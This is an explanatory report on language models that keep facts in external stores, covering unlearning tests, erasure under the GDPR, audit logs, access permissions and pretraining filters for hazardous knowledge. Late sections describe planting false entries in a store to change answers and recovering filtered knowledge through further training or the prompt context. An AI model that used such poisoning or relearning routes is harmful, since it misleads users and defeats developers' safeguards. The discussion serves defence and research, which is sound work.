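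Passing TOFU's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is weaker evidence of forgetting than it may seem. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Deleting 10 authors gives 200 questions to compare, so the test detects a difference only when the gap reaches about 14 percentage points. A model that remembered everything about one deleted author and matched the retain model on the other nine would shift the distribution by at most 10 points, so it would probably pass.

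Model utility measures what the model has kept. It combines three scores: the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, the probability of the right answer, and a version of the truth ratio. Each score covers three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. Maini and colleagues tried four basic unlearning methods, and none made the model forget effectively.

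### How the lookup models did

Zhao and colleagues tested LMLM's approach by making a model unlearn 10 authors. They briefly trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary, already trained model, on Wikipedia text with lookups inserted. After GPT-4o marked the facts in all 4,000 TOFU answers, they put those facts in a database and fine-tuned the model on the marked text. They then deleted the 10 authors' entries from the database, without changing the model's weights or using any data about the other authors. Forget quality rose above 0.05 and model utility did not fall, while NPO, the strongest competitor, lost some utility.

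Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with their 360-million-parameter CO-LMLM. They added the invented authors to its Wikipedia store, fine-tuned the model on the marked biographies, and deleted the entries for the same share of authors. CO-LMLM also passed and kept its utility. They ran NPO five times on an ordinary model of the same size. That model lost utility and answered questions about the remaining authors less well.

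The comparison of probabilities is less reliable than the comparison of answers. Zhao and colleagues scored LMLM's probabilities on text that contained lookups, so they warn against comparing them directly with an ordinary model's. They removed the lookups before scoring the overlap between answers, which avoids this problem.

TOFU also suits a model with a store unusually well. The invented facts never appeared in pretraining, and in fine-tuning the model saw them already marked for lookup, so its weights had little chance to learn them. The researchers knew which entries belonged to each author because they had created them, and they assumed that the store held every fact. TOFU also deletes whole authors, which leaves few records a model could use to work out the missing answers. A real request might instead concern a fact that a hundred web pages mention, in a store that a program built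 from billions of words.

### Facts that survive in the weights or in other entries

When CO-LMLM finds no stored entry similar enough to its query, it continues writing from its weights. Feldman and colleagues chose this so that the model could answer questions the store doesn't cover, but deleting an entry then makes the model fall back on whatever it has memorised. KARLA also falls back on its weights. A system meant to honour deletion requests should probably respond that it has no record, even if that makes it less helpful on other questions.

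Some facts do get into CO-LMLM's weights. The annotators miss some, and the questions they write for training the search can give away others. Feldman and colleagues found that the facts given away are mostly ones that appear later in the same document, and that this puts them into the weights. They found such questions in about 16 of 790 annotations, or 2 percent. At that rate, nearly 5 million of the 240 million entries from Wikipedia would have one.

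Copies of a fact can be hard to find in the store. A CO-LMLM entry for a birthplace contains only the name of the town, a key made of numbers and a link to its source document, so searching the stored text for the person's name won't find it. The links make it easy to delete every fact from one article, but deleting one fact about a person requires finding every document that states it. LMLM's entries do name their subject, but its relations have no standard names, so the same town could be stored under "birthplace", "place of birth" or "born in".

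In practice, a developer could ask the system for the fact in many different ways, delete each entry it finds, and stop when no entry scores above the matching threshold. This would remove the copies that ordinary questions retrieve, but an unusual question might still retrieve another, especially since CO-LMLM's compressed index returns only approximate matches. If the developer also attaches a RAG system, which gave CO-LMLM its best scores, they have to delete the fact from those documents too.

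### A birthplace that other records give away

Tess Harrow, the invented mother from an earlier example, asks a company to remove her birthplace from its store. The store contains these records:

| Subject | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tess Harrow | birthplace | Castrel |
| Tess Harrow | hospital of birth | St Brannoc's |
| St Brannoc's | location | Castrel |
| Tess Harrow | twin brother | Joss Harrow |
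| Joss Harrow | birthplace | Castrel |

The company deletes the top row. A user then asks where Tess was born, and the model looks up her birthplace. LMLM accepts approximate matches, and "hospital of birth" resembles "birthplace", so the search might return "St Brannoc's". If the model then looks up the hospital's location, it gets Castrel, and the system still gives the right answer.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes deep from superficial unlearning. Let K be all the facts a system holds, U the facts removed, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Unlearning a fact k is deep if nobody can derive k from the remaining facts, K without U, by applying R. It is superficial if k is gone but somebody can still derive it. With the rule "a person is born where their hospital of birth is", deleting only the top row is superficial.

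To make the deletion deep, the company has to block every way of inferring the answer while deleting as little else as possible. Deleting the record of Tess's hospital removes only one more fact about her, whereas deleting the hospital's location would affect everyone born there. The answer could still be inferred from her twin's birthplace, since twins are nearly always born in the same town. The company could delete the record that they are twins, but Joss may want to keep it.

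With a readable store, an engineer can list every record about Tess, apply the rules and see which conclusions remain. Nobody can do this with a model's weights. For ordinary models, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes an attempt to trace a fact back to the knowledge that supports it and remove that knowledge too. It also notes that the TOFU benchmark does not check whether a model can reconstruct a deleted fact from related knowledge.

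However, no list of rules will be complete. A model can also use common sense from its weights to make a good guess from weaker clues, such as the town where Tess's parents lived and worked. The better the core reasons, the more it can work out from the remaining facts, so improving its reasoning could reveal facts that a company thought it had deleted.

### Facts that stay in the weights but can be switched off

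Some developers leave facts in the weights but arrange training so that they know where each fact is stored. Ghosal and colleagues first tried letting repeated passages update only a reserved group of neurons, while all other text updated the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, partly because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Removing the reserved neurons also made the model perform worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

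A design called memorization sinks avoids both problems. Each repeated passage switches on its own fixed set of extra neurons, the sinks, which stay off for nearly all other text. The shared neurons train on all text. When a passage appears, both groups start to learn its wording, but other text soon overwrites what the shared neurons learned and rarely changes the sinks. Once the sinks predict the passage well, its loss is low, so training does little more to store the wording elsewhere. The shared neurons also learn to work without any particular set of sinks.

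Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with repeated stories. In ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on stories the model had not seen. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of that gap without harming performance on other text. The remaining gap shows that some memorised wording had reached the shared neurons.

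NULLs, short for Natively Unlearnable LLMs, extend the idea from repeated passages to whole sources, such as an article, a publisher or a group of documents on one topic. The largest experiment used a model with a billion parameters and treated about 6 million Wikipedia articles as separate sources. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons, called the backbone, and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picked 100 neurons from the pool. This selection is the article's mask, and the model used it each time it read the article.

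Two articles share an average of 1.25 of their 100 sink neurons (100 × 100/8,000), so training on one article rarely overwrites what the model learned from another. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the backbone because each article reinforces them there.

### Testing NULLs against a retrained model

To use such a model, a program compares the prompt with every article and switches on the mask of the closest match. To unlearn an article, the developer blocks its mask, and the program switches on the next-closest article's mask instead. Tests of unlearning must include this substitution, because the replacement article may contain some of the same information. For example, if the developer blocks the mask for Tess's article, the program may switch on the mask for her brother's.

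Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured what the model knew with a truth ratio:

TR = probability of a reworded right answer / average probability of several wrong answers

This ratio, TR, is the reciprocal of TOFU's. A probability of 0.20 for the right answer and 0.05 for the wrong ones gives a TR of 4. The researchers counted a fact as known when its TR was above 1. They tested 200 facts found in several articles and 200 found in only one. Blocking the article's mask barely changed the ratios for facts found in several articles, but most of the ratios for facts found in only one fell to nearly zero.

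The results were then compared with those of a model retrained without the target articles. The retrained model still got some article-specific facts right, presumably by working them out from other articles. NULLs with the mask blocked closely matched it, losing the facts that the retrained model got wrong and keeping those it got right.

Matching a retrained model may not be enough for Tess. If her brother's article gives his birthplace, a model retrained without her article could still infer hers, so NULLs would count as successful even if it allowed the same inference. Under the definition of deep unlearning, that result is a failure. Matching a retrained model is the right standard for a publisher who wants to remove the effect of one article, but a person who wants a fact forgotten needs the stricter standard of deep unlearning.

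Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, using one mask for all the books. After blocking the mask, they gave the model the opening words of the first book, and it continued with a passage about a city council. They searched for unusual prompts that would make the model recite the books, but these worked no better than on a model trained without the books. When they fine-tuned the model on part of the text, it relearned the rest at about the same rate as that model. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within 10 training steps.

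Separating the sources had little effect on general ability. On four tests of language and everyday knowledge, NULLs averaged 56.0 percent and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5 percent. The researchers have not shown that the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or that it works in much larger models.

### Comparing a store with source masks

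| | Facts in a store (LMLM, CO-LMLM) | Facts behind masks (NULLs) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit of deletion | One entry | One source, chosen before training |
| Fact stated by several sources | Stays until someone deletes every copy | Stays in the backbone by design |
| Test of forgetting | TOFU, with invented authors | Comparison with a model retrained without the source |
| Resistance to relearning | Untested | Matched the retrained model on Harry Potter |
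| Preparation | Annotate the corpus and build a store | Label each source |
| Work per deletion | Find and remove entries | Block a mask |
| What remains | Whatever the weights learned by accident | All the source's weights |

A store gives finer control than NULLs, because an editor can remove one date and keep the rest of an article. NULLs can remove only whole sources, which must be defined before training. If a developer defined each article as a source, they can't later remove one sentence, and blocking every article that mentions a person would also remove anything else the model learned only from those articles.

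NULLs has stronger evidence of robustness than CO-LMLM because Ghosal and colleagues attacked it in several ways and compared it with a retrained model each time. Running the same attacks on CO-LMLM would show how much of its factual knowledge is absent from its weights.

Making NULLs deletions permanent could strip other articles of their sink neurons as deletions accumulate. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting the weights of a source's sink neurons to zero, but they tested only switching the mask off. In the Wikipedia model, each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles, so erasing one article's neurons removes one or two of the 100 that every other article uses. One deletion is probably harmless, but after 100 separate deletions only about 28 percent of the pool would remain (0.9875^100), and the other articles would have lost most of their sinks.

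A developer could combine the two designs by sending marked facts to a store and giving each source its own sinks to catch the facts that annotators miss. Neither group has tried this.

### What European law asks of erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to data that is truly anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 on how this applies to AI models. Ireland's authority had asked when a model counts as anonymous, when a company may rely on its "legitimate interest" to develop or use a model, and what follows if the company trained it unlawfully.

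The EDPB answered that authorities must judge anonymity case by case, because a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting people's data from it, or obtaining the data by questioning it, is insignificant. Authorities should consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models* explains that the issue is whether anyone can infer personal data from the model, directly or indirectly. Someone might do so indirectly by working out Tess's birthplace from her brother's.

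When a company has processed personal data unlawfully, Article 17 of the GDPR lets the people concerned request erasure, and an authority can order it without a request. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a law journal article, notes that erasure may be technically complex for AI models. If the company makes the model anonymous before deploying it, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. If personal data remains in the model, another company that deploys the model should carry out an appropriate assessment, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*.

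Keeping personal facts in a store gives a company the clearest way to show compliance. The store plainly holds personal data, so the company can treat it like any other database, listing what it holds about Tess, deleting it and recording the deletion. If she asks the company to delete everything about her, the hospital record goes too, and fewer clues remain. The company would still have to show that the core's weights don't hold her data, for example by questioning the core without its store and trying to recover the facts with further training.

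Masks would probably satisfy an authority less easily. A company that runs a NULLs model on its own servers can stop users from reaching a blocked source, but it still has the weights. It could therefore show that it had stopped using the data, but not that it had erased it. If it has released the weights, anyone with the code can recreate the mask from the article's title and switch it back on, which looks like a means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

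No test can fully prove that a fact is gone from a model's weights. Maini and colleagues cite a 2022 result showing that, in some settings, nobody can verify unlearning even with a complete record of training. Keeping facts in a store narrows the problem, because a company can prove that an entry is gone and then only has to address what the core may have learned by accident.

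## What can an outside store tell auditors, and how far can it limit what a model knows?

A log of lookups can show an auditor which entries a model fetched and which documents they came from. It leaves out whatever the model took from its weights, and it cannot prove by itself that an answer depended on a fetched entry. A store can limit what a model knows only when the weights lack the information and nothing else supplies it. Developers can control the weights and the store, but they can rarely control everything that a user pastes in or a web search returns.

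### What a log of lookups records

When an ordinary model states a fact, nothing shows where the fact came from. A lookup does leave a trace, because a program outside the network runs the search and can write down what happened. Suppose a user asks where Tess Harrow, the invented mother from the earlier examples, was born. The log might hold these details:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
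|---|---|---|
| Query | Tess Harrow, birthplace | What the model was trying to find |
| Entry returned | Castrel | Whether the answer repeats it |
| Source document | A Castrel newsletter | Whether the source supports the entry |
| Match score | 0.83 out of 1 | How closely the entry fits the query |
| Time and store version | 3 March, version 118 | What the store contained at that moment |

The Cornell systems could already supply most of this. Each entry in CO-LMLM's store links to a source document, and the search program rejects any entry with a match score below 0.7 (0.6 in LMLM). Zhao and colleagues concede that noise in the database and loose matching can cause errors, but argue that people can easily trace and check these errors.

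When CO-LMLM confused two books called *Rage*, for example, Feldman and colleagues could see that the lookup had returned "Bob Woodward" instead of the novelist Jonathan Kellerman. If an ordinary model had given the same answer, they could not have told whether it had confused the books or made up a name.

The store version matters because entries change. If someone corrects Tess's birthplace on 4 March, an auditor who checks an earlier answer against the store in April will find the new value and may think the model misread it. The company therefore has to keep old versions. But if Tess asks it to erase her birthplace, it has to clear the old versions and the log too, and then it loses the evidence for past answers that used them.

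Such logs would also be long. Feldman and colleagues found one fact every 16 tokens in Wikipedia text. At that rate, a 500-token answer would need about 30 lookups. A service that gave a million such answers a day would log about 30 million lookups, so programs would have to do most of the checking.

### What the log leaves out

The log does not cover facts the model stores in its weights. With its database switched off, the largest LMLM completed 38.5 percent of the T-REx sentences correctly, compared with 58.1 percent with the database on. Some of those were easy guesses, but a model like this can state many facts without a lookup.

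A missing lookup is still informative. When LMLM wrote its biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, it looked up his club but supplied a date from its weights. A program could compare an answer with the lookup log and mark every name and date that matches no entry, so readers know to check those first. This would have caught a common kind of mistake in CO-LMLM's answers to PopQA, where the model never looked up what the question asked about. But it would also mark a lot of correct common knowledge, and readers might learn to ignore the marks.

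The log also doesn't record how the model used an entry. If the system tells an employer that Tess probably speaks a certain dialect because she was born in Castrel, the log contains only "Castrel". The doubtful inference from birthplace to dialect happened inside the network or in its written reasoning.

### Queries that people can read

An auditor can read LMLM's queries, such as "Napoleon, Birth Date". CO-LMLM's query is a list of 960 numbers from inside the network, so an auditor can read what it retrieved but can't tell what it was meant to retrieve. In the *Rage* example, a query in words would show whether it was vague enough to fit any book of that title, or whether it specified the novel and the search returned the wrong author. A vague query would call for fixing the model, and a bad match for fixing the search program.

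Readable queries greatly reduced accuracy. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt LMLM at the size of their own model and trained both on Wikipedia. They also trained a version of CO-LMLM that writes its query as a plain-English question, using the same web text as the main model. The table gives scores in percent for these models, which all have 360 million parameters.

| Model | Readable query | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
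|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, Wikipedia | Yes | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| CO-LMLM, Wikipedia | No | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Written questions, web text | Yes | 15.4 | 43.2 | 7.5 | 38.5 | 25.0 |
| CO-LMLM, web text | No | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

The model that writes questions even did worse on TriviaQA and T-REx than the ordinary web-trained model, which has no store. The wording of the queries may not explain the whole gap, because the systems with written queries relied on a small separate model to match them to entries, and a stronger one might do better. On T-REx, the two Wikipedia models tied.

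CO-LMLM's training may let auditors partly translate its queries into words. Training pulls each hidden state towards a written question with the same answer, so an auditor could run a large list of questions through the model and find the one closest to a logged query. Feldman and colleagues do not report trying this. The match would be a paraphrase from the auditor's list, and it could miss other information in the hidden state.

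### Did the answer depend on the entry?

A log can prove that "Castrel" was in the context before the model answered. But the model may have ignored the entry and given a birthplace it had memorised. To find out, an auditor can change the entry and run the question again:

1. Rerun the question with nothing changed, to confirm that the system gives the same answer.
2. Replace "Castrel" in the returned text with another plausible town, such as "Dunmere", and rerun it.
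3. Compare the answers. If the model now says Dunmere, it was relying on the entry. If it still says Castrel, the answer came from the weights or from something else in the context.

The auditor can also measure the effect with the probability p that the model gives to its original answer:

dependence = ln p(Castrel, original entry) − ln p(Castrel, changed entry)

If p falls from 0.97 to 0.02, the dependence is 3.9. If it falls only to 0.90, the dependence is 0.07, and the cited entry has little effect on the answer. Changing the entry is a better test than deleting it, because after a deletion the search may return another copy of the same fact.

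The test is harder when several entries support one answer. If the context also names the Castrel hospital where Tess was born, the model may keep answering "Castrel" after the birthplace changes, even though the birthplace entry would have been enough on its own. With ten entries, testing every combination of changed and unchanged entries takes 1,024 runs. An auditor would probably change them one at a time, then all at once, and accept less complete results.

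When KARLA's developers altered the facts in its store, its answers nearly always followed the altered facts. This is the strongest evidence that answers can depend on the store, and it makes the log of such a system a good guide to where a short factual answer came from. But the test used single facts, so it gives little evidence about a long argument built from 30 lookups. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that their source masks allow a similar check on whole sources, because an operator can switch a source off and measure how the output changes.

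A store's log can establish where a claim came from, and ordinary models offer nothing as direct. Ruis and colleagues needed an elaborate approximation to estimate which of 5 million documents had influenced an answer. But the log can't establish whether the source was right, so a citation may make people trust an answer more than they should.

### Permissions on entries

An outside store can show a fact to one user and hide it from another. There is no simple way to do this with facts held in a model's weights. Each entry in the store can have a label listing who may see it, and the search program can skip entries the current user may not read. The model never receives those entries, so it doesn't have to withhold them. CO-LMLM's entries could take their labels from the documents they link to. If a fact appears in both a public page and a confidential memo, the store holds two entries, and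 an outsider gets the public one.

The search program has to check the labels before it chooses the closest match. If it checked afterwards and refused, the refusal would reveal that a hidden entry exists. Labels also have to carry over to any text derived from an entry. If an authorised user saves a summary of a confidential memo in a shared folder, the summary needs the memo's label. The company must not train the model on restricted documents, because all users share the same weights.

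In SILO, a 2023 design, developers similarly left legally risky text out of pretraining and put it in a store that the model could use when answering, so an operator could withdraw the text without retraining. Zhao and colleagues cite SILO as evidence that a model trained without certain sources can still predict text competitively if it retrieves well.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives data owners control over weights instead of text. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each owner takes a copy, freezes it, and trains one new module beside it on their own data, which never leaves their computers. The modules are then combined into a single mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router chooses which modules process each token. An operator can remove an owner's module at any time without further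 training. Shi and colleagues mention two uses: coding assistants that must respect an engineer's access rights, and models that need toxic text to detect abuse but should not use it in a public chatbot.

The researchers acted as the owners themselves. In a small version with three private datasets (mathematics, code and educational text), they measured how much separation lowers performance. The table gives scores in percent.

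| Training | Average of eight test groups | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo, with a module for each owner | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| All data together, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| All data together, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo, which keeps the owners' data apart, scored 3.7 points lower on average than a model trained on all the data together with twice the computation. With equal computation, the joint model could process only half the data and scored slightly lower than FlexOlmo. Leaving out the private data lowered scores by 10.9 points on average and by more than 42 in mathematics. In a larger version with seven private datasets, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but barely affected unrelated tasks.

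The drop in mathematics shows the risk of moving a whole dataset into a store. Mathematical text teaches a model how to solve problems, and a lookup cannot replace that skill. So a store with permissions suits a hospital's patient records much better than a publisher's textbooks.

FlexOlmo's modules could leak some of their training text. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 of the mathematics documents and checked whether they could reproduce what followed. A model that had never seen the documents did so for 0.1 percent of them, probably because some text is predictable. The rate was 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module and 1.6 percent for an ordinary model trained further on the documents. For private data, they recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the weights. Someone who breaks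 into an outside store, however, gets every document in full, while a leaked module reveals only a small part of its training text.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights

A developer may want to keep some knowledge out of a model for all users. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the pretraining text could keep a model from learning about biological threats. To measure this, they used a public set of questions on related but harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

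The stricter version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. For the final phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore those it classified as acceptable. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The researchers then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and number of tokens but different filtering.

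The filtered models did no better than chance on the stand-in questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on everyday reasoning, reading and general knowledge outside biology did not noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, and they still had much less of the filtered-out knowledge than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had failed more than ten times sooner. Harmless further training of the kind that many companies do did not restore the missing knowledge.

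This is stronger evidence than any yet reported for the lookup models, which nobody has put through relearning tests. Filtering also removes more than LMLM's masked loss, which keeps names, dates and similar values out of the weights but leaves the surrounding sentences, with their concepts and methods, in the training text. In a hazardous field, the concepts and methods would often matter more than the values.

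O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and they expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good data. The stand-in datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. They also note that their models were small, worked only with text, and had not learned to follow instructions, and that other tests might have drawn out more knowledge. They also tried adding deliberately false text on the same subject to the training data, hoping to strengthen the effect of filtering. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

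Removing text from training data seems to work for limiting knowledge but not for changing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, an outside store can limit which facts a model has but will do little to change how it behaves.

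### Control moves to the context

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it when the prompt supplied it. A safeguard that trains a model to process such text badly reduced this ability and complemented the filter, but no combination held up in every test.

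A reasoning core would be especially prone to this, since it is trained to use whatever it reads. The training that made OCC-RAG faithful to the passages it is given would make it equally faithful to a hazardous passage. Because a reasoning core stores little knowledge in its weights, limiting what the system knows depends mainly on controlling what enters its context.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running the model on its own servers could keep a database of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, and open it only to trusted users. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous visitor would then use the same model with different stores. But if the company publishes the weights, it can't control what other people put in the model's context.

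People disagree about how much filtering achieves when a model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a user can find hazardous information with a search tool, the user could have read it without the model, so the model adds little. A sceptic would answer that a model also helps by explaining a difficult text and connecting it to others, which multiple-choice questions about a single abstract do not measure. In favour of filtering, the test supplied exactly the right abstract, whereas someone with a filtered model would have to find the right text themselves or rely on a model that lacks the field's basic concepts, much as a model that has never learned about ortho- and para-hydrogen cannot search for them.

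### What permissions cannot stop

Permissions that restrict which entries a model can read do not stop it from working out restricted facts from the entries it is allowed to read. Suppose a manager may see the average salary of a five-person team, 50,000 euros, and the salaries of four members, which add up to 190,000. The fifth person must earn 60,000, although the search program never returned that entry. People could always make such deductions, but a model that reasons well and reads thousands of entries will find many more of them. An operator can test for the conclusions it most wants to prevent, but it cannot list them all.

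Users also bring their own text, which the operator of a central store cannot control. Altman's ideal model would have every email, book and conversation of a person's life in its context. That lack of control is right for a person's own letters, but it also means that a hospital's permissions do not protect a record that a doctor has copied into a private notebook. A core that can also search the open web is much less limited than the same core with only a Wikipedia store.

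O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The same is true of a published store. Feldman and colleagues have released their annotations of Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text for other researchers to build on, and anyone with enough computing power could use them to build a similar store. This is a benefit for encyclopedic facts, but labels on restricted material work only as long as the program that holds the data enforces them.

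### Planted entries

Anyone who can add text to the collection behind a store may be able to change what the model says. CO-LMLM uses only the closest entry for each lookup, so it retrieves a false date for a battle whenever that date's key is nearest to the query, even if a thousand other pages give the right one. A small model that follows its store as closely as KARLA does will then repeat the false date. A planted entry also takes effect as soon as the operator adds the document, without any training.

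An operator can find and remove a planted entry just as quickly. The operator can look up the source document in the log and delete every entry linked to it, which also removes the document's other false claims. Removing false text that a model learned in training requires unlearning, which can damage the model. An operator could also retrieve entries from several independent documents and accept a value only when most of them agree. This would require several times as many lookups, and it would not help with an obscure fact that only one document states. A store drawn from a few checked references would be safer than one drawn from the web, but it would answer fewer questions.

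Nobody has tested the Cornell models against deliberate planting. Their developers studied only accidental errors, such as a wrongly marked date.

### Who runs the store

Zhao and colleagues see editing the database as a direct way to control what a model knows. Whether that is good depends on who makes the edits. A government that wants an ordinary model to stop mentioning a massacre would have to retrain it or adjust its weights, which may damage other abilities and leave traces. With an outside store, the government could delete the entries in minutes, and could do so only for users in one country. When a lookup finds nothing, LMLM receives the word "unknown", and a user cannot tell whether the fact was removed or was never there.

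Defenders of outside stores can point out that developers of ordinary models already choose what text goes into training, and that outsiders have no good way to list what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter harmful text from pretraining, but none gives precise details of what it removed. The operator of a store could publish its contents and a record of every deletion, and outsiders could compare copies. Users could also change stores, since LMLM's text queries would work with any database in the same format. Building a new store for CO-LMLM takes one pass of the annotator and one pass of the model over the chosen documents, which a university library could manage for a modest collection.

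Most people would probably keep the default store, because the largest CO-LMLM store is far too big for a phone's memory and few users will build or host an alternative. Goedecke hoped that small models would keep power from concentrating in a few giant laboratories. But if everyone's small model queries the same company's store, that company gains much of the power the laboratories lose.

The operator of a remote store also learns what people look up, even if the model runs on their own phones. A person who asks about a symptom, a drug and then a divorce lawyer has told the operator a good deal. CO-LMLM's unreadable queries would be little protection, because the operator knows which entries it sent back. The queries may even reveal more than a question in words would, since a hidden state reflects the text that came before it, though nobody has measured how much an operator could recover.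 Still, a local core would send only its lookups, while someone who uses a hosted chatbot sends the company the entire conversation.

Keeping the store on the user's own device avoids this exposure, and a store limited to Wikipedia would need only about 23 GB for its keys. An outside auditor would then have no log to inspect unless the user kept one and shared it.
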